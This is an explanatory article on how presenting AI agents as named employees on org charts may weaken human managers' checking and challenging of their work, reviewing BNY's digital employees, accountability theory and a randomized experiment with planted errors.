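# How treating AI agents as colleagues affects people's willingness to challenge them

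## What it means to make an AI agent a colleague

Some employers now present AI software to their staff as a fellow worker. They give it a name, a job title, a manager and sometimes a box on the organizational chart. People still have to approve much of its output, so it matters whether presenting the software as a colleague makes them less willing to challenge that output.

The New York bank BNY has nearly 140 of what it calls "digital employees". According to *The making of a frontier firm*, a profile of the bank by Microsoft, one of its suppliers, each has a login, an avatar, an employee number in the bank's directory, and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews the results. They also have email addresses and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The first one BNY built for its payments team reads the vendor's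 address on a cross-border payment, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a person, who must decide how closely to check it.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of an agent in an accounts department named Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. When an invoice arrives, Heath Ledger extracts the vendor, amount and due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo recommending that the company approve, reject or hold the payment. It can chase missing documents and schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run by itself, but it cannot release the money until a human manager signs off.

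### Agents, employees and labels

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers prompts. An AI employee is an AI agent to which an organization has given a standing role, usually with a name, a title and set duties. Wiles and colleagues, of Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), point out that the underlying technology is often the same. A company could give its invoice software a human name and a job title without changing the code. "Tool", "teammate" and "employee" are role labels, which can be applied to a system regardless of its technology.

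An employer who makes an AI agent a colleague decides separately whether to give it a name, a job title and a place on the org chart. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a company where the agent is called Kevin and where, a manager told the researchers, people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong. Plenty of software, such as Siri, has a name but no title or place on the chart.

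Employers also differ in whether they present the system as below, level with or above the person. The software firm CollectivIQ sells agents as "Digital Direct Reports", which puts them below (Mitchell, 2026, *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*). A logistics executive whom Wiles and colleagues interviewed called the company's agent "technically an equivalent peer". Workers seem to care a good deal about rank. In a 2025 survey commissioned by the software company Workday, three-quarters of respondents were comfortable working with AI agents, but only 30% were comfortable being managed by one, according to Computer Weekly's *Workday research*.

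The last of the five is real authority, meaning what the system can do without prior approval. Authority can vary independently of the other four. A script with no name might pay invoices, while an agent with an avatar and an impressive title can only write drafts. Employers tend to change several of these things at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected people's behavior.

### What counts as a challenge

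If the payments agent picks the wrong York, the reviewer can check the work by opening the original instruction and comparing the addresses. She can object by sending the payment back and saying the country looks wrong. She can override the agent by correcting the code herself and letting the payment go through. Or she can report the error to others, such as the agent's supervisor or the bank's risk staff, so that somebody looks into why it happened.

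"Challenge" here covers all four acts, but they don't necessarily increase or decrease together. A reviewer who corrects the same mistake every morning is checking and overriding, but the mistake will persist because she never reports it. A junior employee might spot an error and say nothing. Studies usually measure only one of the four, so a finding that people check less doesn't show that they speak up less.

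Escalation, which means asking for another person's review before signing off, is harder to classify. A careful reviewer may escalate after finding something odd, but a reviewer may also escalate to avoid doing the checking. In a randomized experiment that Wiles and colleagues ran alongside their survey, one group of managers caught fewer errors and asked for more second reviews.

A few other terms describe how people respond to machines. Deference is accepting a system's output or instruction without scrutinizing it as closely as one could have. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Conformity is shifting one's judgment toward that of a group, and it becomes relevant when several agents give the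 same answer.

Employers should want appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so more challenge is not always better. At BNY, for example, reviewers kept sending back some of the payments agent's responses. Microsoft reports that the responses were not wrong; the reviewers had habits left over from how people used to do the work.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 payments and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who approves everything lets all 20 bad payments through. A second reviewer sends back 200, including all the bad ones, delaying 180 correct payments. A third sends back 25, of which 18 are bad. The second reviewer challenges the agent far more often than the third but catches only two more errors. Whether catching those two errors is worth delaying another 173 correct payments depends on the cost of a missed error, which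 can be enormous for a bank payment and close to nothing for a typo in a job advertisement.

Second reviews also take time. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), BCG consultant Matthew Kropp says that when people avoid responsibility by passing work on, they create more work for someone else in the organization.

### How common the practice is

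Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organization's leadership positions AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart.

Two-thirds of the managers were directors, vice presidents or executives, and about 85% were in the United States, with others in Canada and the European Union. The researchers recruited them through a commercial expert network and accepted only private-sector managers who had at least two years' experience and reviewed relevant documents at least quarterly. The draft paper dates the survey to January 2025, which is probably a misprint for 2026, since Wiles first came across the practice at a conference in October 2025, according to *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, a July 2026 New York Times article carried by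 The Star.

The 23% is a share of managers, not companies, so a large bank with many managers is more likely to appear in it than a small firm. The figure is also self-reported, and it combines formal organizational charts with workflow charts, which may only show who handles what.

Managers at large companies are the most likely to report having AI agents on an org chart. Among managers with agents on a chart, 31% worked at companies of more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of managers without them. Given the make-up of the whole sample, that means roughly a third of managers at companies of that size have agents on a chart. Wiles and colleagues also single out technology and financial services, but the gaps are small in both industries (22% against 17% for technology, 19% against 16% for finance).

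Organizations that put AI agents on their charts do not always call AI a teammate either. Of the managers with agents on a chart, 51% said that their organization frames AI as a teammate and 76% said that it frames AI as a tool, so at least a quarter must have said both.

A July 2026 version of the same paper keeps the 23% figure, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. McKinsey's yearly survey measures the use of agents, whatever anyone calls them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at large organizations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. This suggests there are more agents that could be given titles, but it doesn't show how many have them.

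Surveys suggest that employers are more likely than employees to see AI as a coworker. BCG (2025) found that 76% of executives surveyed saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. BriefGlance's *The AI Divide* (2026) reports that 41% of employers see AI as a teammate, while only 20% of employees are willing to call it a coworker. The latter figures deserve less weight because they are a secondhand report of a software vendor's survey. If the gap is real, the employers who choose the label believe in it more than the employees who have to work with the AI.

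### How it spread

On July 9, 2024, the chief executive of Lattice, which sells human resources software, announced that it would be the first company to give "digital workers" official employee records. Franklin (2024) promised in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment* that customers could onboard and train these workers, set them goals and performance metrics, and assign them a manager. A screenshot showed a digital worker called Piper on an organizational chart.

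Lattice dropped the plan on July 12, three days after announcing it, and added a note to the announcement saying it would "not further pursue digital workers in the product". *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI 'workers'* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes the backlash and quotes a reply from Sawyer Middeleer, chief of staff at an AI sales company, that the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees". A month later, Lattice's CEO, Franklin, was still defending the idea in HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains 'big misunderstanding' over AI rollout* (2024). Middeleer's complaint was about the dignity of human staff, which is a separate concern from whether anyone would check Piper's work properly.

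Other companies continued to describe agents as part of the workforce. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart?* (2025) cited his remark as a sign of where the industry was heading. The next month Workday, a much larger seller of personnel software than Lattice, launched a system for managing agents. In Workday's *The Next Generation of Workforce Management is Here* (2025), its chief executive described one platform for "employees, contingent workers, and agents", which is fairly close to what Lattice had dropped seven months earlier.

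By autumn 2025, BNY had over 100 digital employees, which its *AI In the Next Phase* describes as having "distinct personas, credentials and supervisors". By February 2026 it had 134, alongside about 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). That is about one for every 360 people. CollectivIQ's AI direct reports followed in August 2026, with roles in project management, recruitment, software engineering and executive support.

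### Why employers do it

One reason for the label is that leaders hope it will signal their AI ambitions to investors and customers, according to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues at BCG's research institute. At the conference where Wiles first heard of the practice, two human resources executives said it raised productivity and put their companies on the cutting edge.

Leaders also hope that a humanlike agent will feel less foreign to the people who have to work with it. That is reasonable, since a company gets nothing from software its staff avoid. However, Kropp and colleagues did not find that the label made people meaningfully more eager to adopt AI.

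The better case for treating AI agents as colleagues is about management. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that companies miss out on AI's value because they have not reorganized work around it. Fuller says that treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, would help leaders decide which work should go to people and which to machines. Humans should remain responsible for oversight and risk, in Fuller's view. BNY's practice fits this reasoning. The bank limited its payments agent to one small task so that staff could audit it, and supervisors watch a dashboard of processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. Microsoft reports that payment validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds.

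Lattice made a similar argument in 2024. Franklin wrote that companies would hire digital workers anyway, and that somebody had to work out how to do it transparently and accountably.

These are good reasons to give an agent a fixed job, restricted access and a named person who answers for it, but weaker reasons to give it a human name such as Kevin. An employer could keep the agent's supervisor, login and dashboard while everyone still calls it a tool.

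## Why a title might change how closely people check

A manager who receives an invoice memo from an AI agent named Heath Ledger has to decide whether to open the original invoice or just sign. The agent's job title doesn't change the memo, so if the title makes her check less carefully, it must do so by changing how she weighs that decision. Most theories of how this could happen come from research on human organizations or cockpit automation, so they have to be adapted somewhat to apply to an AI employee.

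### A simple model of checking

Suppose that the manager checks the memo when

s × p × q × L > c

Here s is the share of responsibility she feels for the result, p is the chance that the memo contains an error, q is the chance that checking would find it, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the time and effort checking would take her. The left side is the average loss that checking would prevent, multiplied by the share she feels responsible for.

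If p = 0.2, q = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 4.5, checking prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. These four values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If she feels half responsible (s = 0.5), she weighs a loss of 5 against c, so she checks. If a title lowers her share of the responsibility to 0.4, she weighs a loss of only 4 and signs without checking. A fall of this size is plausible. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the AI-employee label lowered the share that one group of managers assigned to themselves from 51% to about 42%.

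In this example, people stop checking below 0.45, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 would make no difference, but a fall from 0.46 to 0.44 would end the checking. The same title could therefore change some people's behavior completely and have no effect on others'.

If the company then installs a better system and p drops to 0.02, checking prevents an average loss of only 1. That doesn't justify a cost of 4.5, even for someone who feels fully responsible, so she rightly stops checking. Less checking therefore doesn't prove that a title has done harm.

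If the company bears the whole loss and the whole cost of checking, it wants the manager to check whenever the error rate is above 9%. A manager who feels half responsible stops checking once the rate falls below 18%, so between 9% and 18% she skips checks the company wants her to make.

### Who feels responsible

A title can reduce checking most directly by lowering s. Wiles and colleagues argue that people treat a tool's output, like a figure from a spreadsheet, as part of their own work, which they have to verify before signing. An employee's output feels like someone else's work, so people more readily blame whoever produced it for a mistake. A company can discipline or retrain a human employee, but it can't punish software. Wiles and colleagues call this mismatch an "accountability wedge". One manager told them that nobody would withhold the AI's bonus over a mistake, "but it's not on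 you as a human, it's on the technology".

This argument depends on people thinking harder when they expect to answer for the result, which they do only sometimes. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect or makes them worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic and others in which it made them cling to projects that had already cost them money. They also point out that unless accountability makes people better at telling good work from bad, it only changes which mistakes they make. A manager who feels more responsible may simply reject more invoices, including correct ones.

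How accountability affects people's thinking depends a lot on the audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the idea that people who know their audience's views tend to adopt them, while people who don't know them think more self-critically. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

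Most reviewers of an AI employee probably have a good idea of what leadership would like to hear. If the chief executive has publicly welcomed the company's digital staff, for example, making a manager more accountable to leadership might make her less critical. *Do the Right Thing* found a similar effect in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led the participants, who were staff from several advertising agencies, to favor information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over accurate information.

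Studies of automation are closer to the case of an AI agent. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had to watch the instruments themselves missed 0.18. Among students with the aid, those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44 among 39 people). But Skitka asked them about this afterwards, so their answers may partly reflect how they had behaved.

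Skitka also compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found no significant difference in the number of errors. This gives little support to the idea that a second reviewer will solve the problem, though having a second person check might have helped just enough to offset each partner's reliance on the other.

Researchers have had mixed results when trying to make people feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports a similar association among students and commercial pilots. In a simulated combat task with 52 students, accountability removed the extra errors that came with a less reliable aid, according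 to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. But reminding people using an AI hiring tool that the final decision was theirs didn't help, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*.

For this reason, s has to mean the responsibility people feel, which may differ from the responsibility their employer has told them they have. The explanation would look wrong if a title shifted blame to the agent but people checked as much as before, or if they checked less while feeling just as responsible. The explanation also implies that people would check a human employee's draft less than a tool's, since the employee's draft is someone else's work too.

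### Who knows enough to object

The manager who signs off on the payment has the right to refuse it, but she may not know enough to use that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In the paper's model, a boss has probability E of learning enough to judge the options, and a subordinate has probability e. The boss chooses the option she prefers if she is informed, and otherwise approves an informed subordinate's proposal, because picking something else blindly would probably turn out worse.

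The subordinate therefore has real authority in (1 − E) × e of cases. If the manager understands 30% of the invoices well enough to judge them (E = 0.3) and the software has the relevant facts for 90% (e = 0.9), the software in effect decides 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of them, although she signs every one. Overload and urgency raise that share because they leave her less time to understand the invoices.

Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss in a human organization can gain by holding back from overruling a subordinate, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Invoice software presumably doesn't reduce its effort when someone rejects its work, so there is one less reason to defer to it.

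A title gives neither side new information, which is a problem for this explanation. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the employee label makes managers more willing to rely on the producer, which gives the producer more real authority. That could happen if the manager stops reading invoices because reading them is now Heath Ledger's job. In the model, she would then be less likely to find an error when she did check (a lower q), or would need more time to find it (a higher c). If the label affected reviewers who knew the invoices well and had plenty of time as strongly as it affected other reviewers, lack of information would not explain the effect.

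### What the title suggests about the agent

A title may also lower the manager's estimate of p. People usually have to earn a title such as "senior accounts analyst", so it suggests that they have done competent work, but an employer can give software the same title on its first day. Junior titles should have the opposite effect, and managers might check an AI "intern" more than a plain tool.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine mistaken beliefs of this kind among people who hand work to AI. In the model, workers who overestimate the AI's success rate hand over too much, and their employer is more likely to get worse results. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand, which limits both gains and losses.

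Perceived competence is hard to separate from responsibility as an explanation. In Skitka's experiment, missed events correlated 0.44 both with believing that the aid made responses more accurate and with feeling that it had taken over responsibility. A researcher could ask reviewers to estimate the AI's error rate before they start. If they gave the same estimate for a "tool" and a "senior analyst" but still checked the "senior analyst" less, perceived competence would not explain the difference.

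Manners might also affect how closely people check an agent's work. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people apply familiar social rules to machines, sometimes without noticing, and psychologists have tested whether people are polite even to ordinary computers. The rules depend on the relationship; for example, a boss can give an employee orders, but not the other way round. Calling an agent a direct report might therefore make it easier to correct, since correcting work is part of a manager's job, while calling it a peer or a supervisor might make it harder.

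Politeness should reduce open objections more than it reduces private checking, because opening the original invoice in private offends nobody. If private checking fell as much as open objections, politeness would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### How the practice becomes normal

Listing an agent on an org chart may affect people in a way that a name alone does not. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as modern and proper, whether or not they help get the work done. People then take these structures for granted. Inspecting them closely becomes awkward, because it implies that somebody may be incompetent or acting in bad faith, and it might reveal that the structure doesn't work. Organizations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence".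 In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates.

An AI agent on an org chart fits this description fairly well, especially if leaders put it there to impress investors. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the label should matter mainly in companies that have agents on their charts, because managers elsewhere may dismiss it as empty talk. Meyer and Rowan also expected closer control where output is easy to evaluate. A title should therefore make less difference to someone reviewing country codes, which are either right or wrong, than to someone reviewing job descriptions.

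The theory would lose support if the label worked just as well in companies without agents on their organization charts, or had the same effect on easy and hard material. Even if it passed those tests, Meyer and Rowan were mostly explaining how whole organizations avoid scrutiny, and applying their explanation to a single manager reading a memo is a further step.

Habit can also lead people to stop checking. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights. The original design did not allow for such damage, but the engineers came to treat it as an acceptable risk because those flights had returned safely.

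Something similar could happen with skipped checks. Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, and only one error in ten causes trouble that the reviewer hears about. If she approves 200 payments without checking, about four errors will go through, but there is a two-in-three chance that she will hear of none. She may take the silence as a sign that the agent is reliable, and check even less.

Reviewers may check an agent's work less as approvals pass without a problem. This would happen with a tool as well, so it doesn't predict that a title has an effect by itself. A title might speed up the decline by letting the reviewer think of a skipped check as delegation. The explanation would be wrong if people kept checking at the same rate through months of uneventful approvals, but a one-off experiment can't test that.

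### Reasons to expect more challenge

People may also challenge an AI colleague more readily than a human one. People often keep quiet at work because of evaluation apprehension, the worry that whoever they are dealing with will judge them badly. A junior accountant who questions a senior colleague's figures may look foolish if the figures are right, but she may worry less about being judged by software. Researchers have measured this worry in people working under AI supervisors. The argument fails if people feel just as anxious with an agent as with a human colleague, or if feeling less anxious doesn't make them speak up.

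People other than the agent may also judge an employee who challenges it. Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI as "layered" because the company that provides the system also shapes them. In a workplace, the agent may have a human supervisor and an executive who championed it. An employee who reports Kevin's mistakes may reasonably fear the executive's reaction, even if they don't fear Kevin's.

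People may also credit software with less of a mind. Earp and colleagues list AI's likely lack of conscious experience among the differences from humans that affect which social roles it can fill. Someone who thinks an agent has no feelings has no need to spare them. She may also find it odd to blame something without intentions, and so keep more of the responsibility herself. If this is right, people who attribute less of a mind to an agent should challenge it more and blame it less.

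People may also check an AI more closely because they distrust algorithms. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite earlier research in which people penalized algorithms more than humans for errors. They argue that reliance may depend on the kind of decision. Managers who report figures to others may expect their audience to value an algorithm's objectivity, but having to answer for the figures may also make them examine its flaws more closely. Distrust raises the manager's estimate of p, so she should check an AI more closely than a person who makes equally many errors. If she checked both equally, that would be evidence against this explanation.

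These arguments all compare a machine with a person, but an employer choosing a title is deciding what to call the same machine. A name and a job title could make software seem more like a person, with opinions and feelings, and so make it harder to challenge. People might then challenge an AI employee more than a human colleague but less than the same software presented as a tool.

### Less checking without a title

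Huang and colleagues show that people could check too little even if the AI had no title and everyone judged its abilities correctly. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, or give it to the AI and either accept or verify the result. She chooses the option that is best for her, given her own rewards, losses and effort.

Once she has given the task to the AI, their condition for verifying is similar to the simple model. In plainer notation than theirs, verifying is worthwhile when

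(1 − a) × f × (w × V − R) > C

where a is the AI's chance of success, f is her chance of detecting an error, w is her chance of getting the task right when she redoes it, V is how much better off she is after success than after failure, R is the cost of redoing the task, and C is the cost of verifying. If redoing the task is free and always works, this becomes the simple model: 1 − a is p, f is q, C is c, and V takes the place of s × L.

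In Huang and colleagues' model, workers check too little because they have less at stake than their employer. In one numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, so the worker behaves roughly as if she felt 54% responsible. The model doesn't include titles or blame, but a title that moved blame to the software would widen the gap between the worker's stake and the employer's.

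Their model also covers the decision to use the AI, which the simple one leaves out. A worker who is good at finding the AI's errors can safely hand work over, but one who is bad at it may also do so because it saves her enough effort to be worthwhile, even though her employer gets worse results. The switch to using the AI can be abrupt, because in the basic model she gives it either all of the work or none. A more capable AI can make results worse, because people who check badly may start handing over work they used to do well themselves.

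Huang and colleagues illustrate this with data on a clinician who read 38 patient cases. They counted a case as correct only if the answers on all 14 possible conditions matched the experts'. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI got 14 right alone, and the clinician using the AI got 15 right in about a third less time. They calculated that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases for one clinician proves very little, but it is an example of the trade-off they describe, in which people spend less time and get slightly worse results.

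People may check too little even without a title. To isolate the title's effect, researchers have to give reviewers the same documents, with the same errors, and change only how the author is described.

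## The experiment that put an AI employee on the org chart

In an experiment, Wiles and colleagues gave managers documents with planted errors and told them that an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee had written the drafts. Across all managers, the supposed author did not significantly affect how well they found the errors. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on an org chart did worse when they thought an AI employee had written the draft. Most of the press coverage concerns these managers, who made up less than a quarter of those surveyed.

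The researchers have revised the paper at least twice since their preliminary draft of March 2026. The July version, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still has a 16% drop as its main figure, according to HCAMag. A newer version by Wiles and colleagues, which the technology writer Ragnar Heil described in a November newsletter, reports a 17% drop and the same figures for extra reviews and blame. The detailed results below come from the tables in the March draft.

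### How the experiment worked

The experiment ran from January 9 to 16, 2026, according to *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's entry in a public trial registry, so the 2025 date in the draft is a misprint.

At the end of the survey, the 1,261 managers checked a short document for errors, which gave the researchers a baseline measure of their ability. About a week later, 857 of them came back for the main task. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check and analyzed the other 813. They had randomly assigned 261 of these to the AI-tool group, 274 to the AI-employee group and 278 to the human-employee group.

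HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. They had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, flagging errors and adding comments. The documents and the errors were the same in all three groups.

The groups differed only in the introduction they read. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the budgets themselves with an AI tool. Those in the AI-employee group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", a direct report who appeared on the department's org chart. Those in the human-employee group read that the drafts came from Alex, also a direct report on the chart.

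After the review, the researchers asked whether managers wanted someone else to check the documents too. When they risked nothing by saying yes, 97% of the tool group did, so the researchers learned very little from the answers. They then asked again with tickets at stake. A manager who said yes would gain three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lose three if she had caught more than half. If she said no, she kept the tickets she had. This time, only 46% of the tool group asked for a review.

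Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organization's leadership and anyone else.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the documents contain ten errors. A manager flags six passages, and four of them are errors. Her precision, the share of her flags that are right, is 4/6, or about 67%. Her recall, the share of the errors she finds, is 4/10, or 40%.

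It is easy to do well on one of these while doing badly on the other. If she flagged one obvious error and stopped, her precision would be 100% but her recall only 10%. If she flagged every line, she would find all ten errors and bury them in false alarms. The researchers therefore used a score called F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The manager who raised six flags gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50. If she had stopped after one obvious error, she would have scored only 0.18, because F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall.

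The real managers did about as well as the one in the example. The tool group averaged 0.70 for precision, 0.41 for recall and 0.48 for F1. They missed about six in ten errors with no AI employee involved, so checking was fairly poor even before any effect of the label. The F1 results cover 713 managers, because the other 100 did not submit a review that the researchers could score.

### No clear effect across all managers

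The AI-employee group's F1 score was 0.003 lower than the tool group's, or about a third of a point on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower to about 3 points higher, which is narrow enough to rule out a large effect on managers in general.

The label had no significant effect on costly requests for review, which rose by 2 points, or on the share of accountability that managers gave themselves, which fell by 1.5 points. It also didn't significantly change how much authority managers would give the AI, or whether they would rather spend money on the AI or on new staff (88% of the tool group chose the AI). It did increase the share who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, which was 58% in the tool group and 11 points higher with the label.

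Wiles and colleagues reply that most of these managers worked at companies without AI agents on their org charts, where the phrase "AI employee" means little. They may be right, but then this experiment gives an employer with no agents on its chart no reason to expect the phrase alone to make its managers careless.

### Managers whose companies already chart AI agents

The results were different for managers who had said in the survey that their company lists AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. The changes below are relative to managers at the same kind of company who thought they were reviewing a tool's work.

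| Outcome | AI tool | Change with AI employee | Change with human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Recall | 0.37 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Asked for a costly review | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Accountability given to self | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | no AI involved |

For every ten planted errors, these managers found about 3.7 when a tool had supposedly made the drafts and about 3.0 when ALEX-3 had.

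Precision also seems to have fallen, although this result is less certain. If managers had spotted the errors but felt awkward about correcting a colleague, they would likely have flagged fewer passages and been right about a larger share of them. The drop in both precision and recall looks more like careless reading than politeness.

The increase in requests for review is statistically the strongest result. The share of managers who asked rose from 50% to about 72%, even though they stood to lose tickets if they had done well.

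Krass's story of the agent called Kevin illustrates how the shift in blame can sound. "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" is a sensible question for whoever maintains the software, but it leaves out the person who approved Kevin's work. The story is one manager's account from outside the experiment, and it doesn't show that people at that company check less.

Wiles told HCAMag that people might blame a spreadsheet for their own mistakes if they called it Steve. In the New York Times article carried by The Star, Wiles suggested that managers may blame the technical staff or the executives who wanted AI employees. The experiment does not support the suggestion about executives. In companies that put AI agents on their org charts, managers assigned leadership a share of accountability about 3 points lower when the AI was labeled an employee.

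It is harder to show that managers checked less because they felt less responsible. The researchers asked about accountability after the review, so managers who knew they had done a poor job may have shifted the blame afterwards. One of the paper's robustness checks also counts against this explanation. At companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, the label moved about 5.5 points of accountability onto the AI system, a highly significant shift, but managers checked just as well, with no drop in F1.

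### The comparison with a human employee

Managers were not careless with drafts from Alex, the human employee, as they should have been if people simply check delegated work less because it belongs to someone else. Across the whole sample, F1 was practically the same for Alex as for the tool. In companies that put AI agents on the org chart, managers seem to have reviewed Alex's work slightly better than the tool's and asked for fewer second reviews.

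Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as something new, neither a tool nor a human subordinate. In the article carried by The Star, Wiles says this is because managers expect to answer for their human staff's mistakes and for their own mistakes with a tool, but don't feel the same responsibility for an AI employee.

The accountability figures fit this only loosely. Managers reviewing Alex's work kept 56% of the accountability on average, slightly less than the 59% in the tool group. They gave 35% to their team, which presumably includes Alex, compared with 21% in the tool group. So they shared accountability with a human employee but still checked the work properly.

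The statistical comparison between ALEX-3 and Alex is also weaker than it looks. To get the most out of a small subgroup, the researchers' main model lets the AI-employee label have a different effect in companies that list AI agents on their org charts, but assumes that the tool and human-employee groups differ by the same amount in every company. They then present a separate test with the human employee as the baseline. Its key figures (−0.084 for F1 and +0.251 for costly reviews) had to match those of the main test to the last digit, because both tests compare the AI-employee group with the same pool of tool and human-employee managers. The second test therefore adds no new evidence.

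Pooling probably also makes the estimated drop in F1 slightly too large. Before any effect of the AI-employee label, the model puts F1 about 2.5 points lower in companies that list agents on their org charts, but the tool group's raw averages were 5 points apart (0.44 against 0.49). If 0.44 is the right baseline for ALEX-3's reviewers, the label lowered their F1 by less than the model estimates. The human employee's estimated advantage over the tool is probably too large as well, because the model used for it pools the tool group with the AI-employee group, which did badly. Estimating each of the three groups separately would be a better test.

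### How far to trust the subgroup result

Labels were randomly assigned within the subgroup, as in the whole sample, so the effect of the label on these managers is a valid experimental estimate. But companies weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their org charts, so the experiment can't show that the charts made these managers respond differently.

They differ from other managers in several ways. They are more likely to hold the rank of manager rather than director or executive (43% against 30%), and their own bosses are more likely to encourage them to use AI (71% against 53%). They are even a little more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%). The researchers also relied on these managers' own reports that the chart exists.

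Wiles and colleagues checked three other explanations by splitting the sample by daily AI use, whether the manager worked in technology, and company size. None of the splits produced the same pattern, and none showed a significant difference in the label's effect on F1. This is useful evidence, especially on company size, since the companies with agents on their charts tend to be large. The checks don't cover the managers' own rank, and they test each explanation separately rather than alongside the chart in one model.

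The subgroup is small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, as in the survey, it had about 187 people, or roughly 60 in each experimental group, and fewer with an F1 score. The label's effect on F1 was 8.4 points worse in companies that chart agents than in others, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 point to 16. For costly reviews, the difference was 25 points, with an interval from about 8 to 42. The evidence for a shift in accountability is even weaker, because the differences in accountability given to oneself and to the AI are significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%.

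Researchers can divide a sample in many ways, and some divisions will show an effect by luck. If a label has no effect and researchers test five unrelated splits, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Registering the split in advance removes most of this risk. The public part of Bedard's registry entry lists the three groups, the outcomes and an expected sample of about 790, close to the final 813. It doesn't mention org charts, and the full analysis plan is available only on request. Heil writes that the org-chart split was not the main one the researchers had registered.

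In the researchers' favor, they asked about the charts before the experiment, and they have a theoretical reason to expect a title to matter more where the organization takes it seriously. The result on costly reviews is also strong enough that it is less likely than the others to be due to luck. Even so, the subgroup finding needs a second experiment, preferably with several hundred managers from companies that have agents on their charts.

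### What else differed between the prompts

The researchers describe the experiment as varying only the supposed author, but the introductions differed in other ways that could affect checking. The tool group read "you used an AI tool" and that they had only recently started using it, while ALEX-3 was introduced as having been on the team for six months. Most people would check a new tool more closely than one that had been in use for six months, whatever its title. They might also check a draft they had made themselves more closely than one someone else had handed them.

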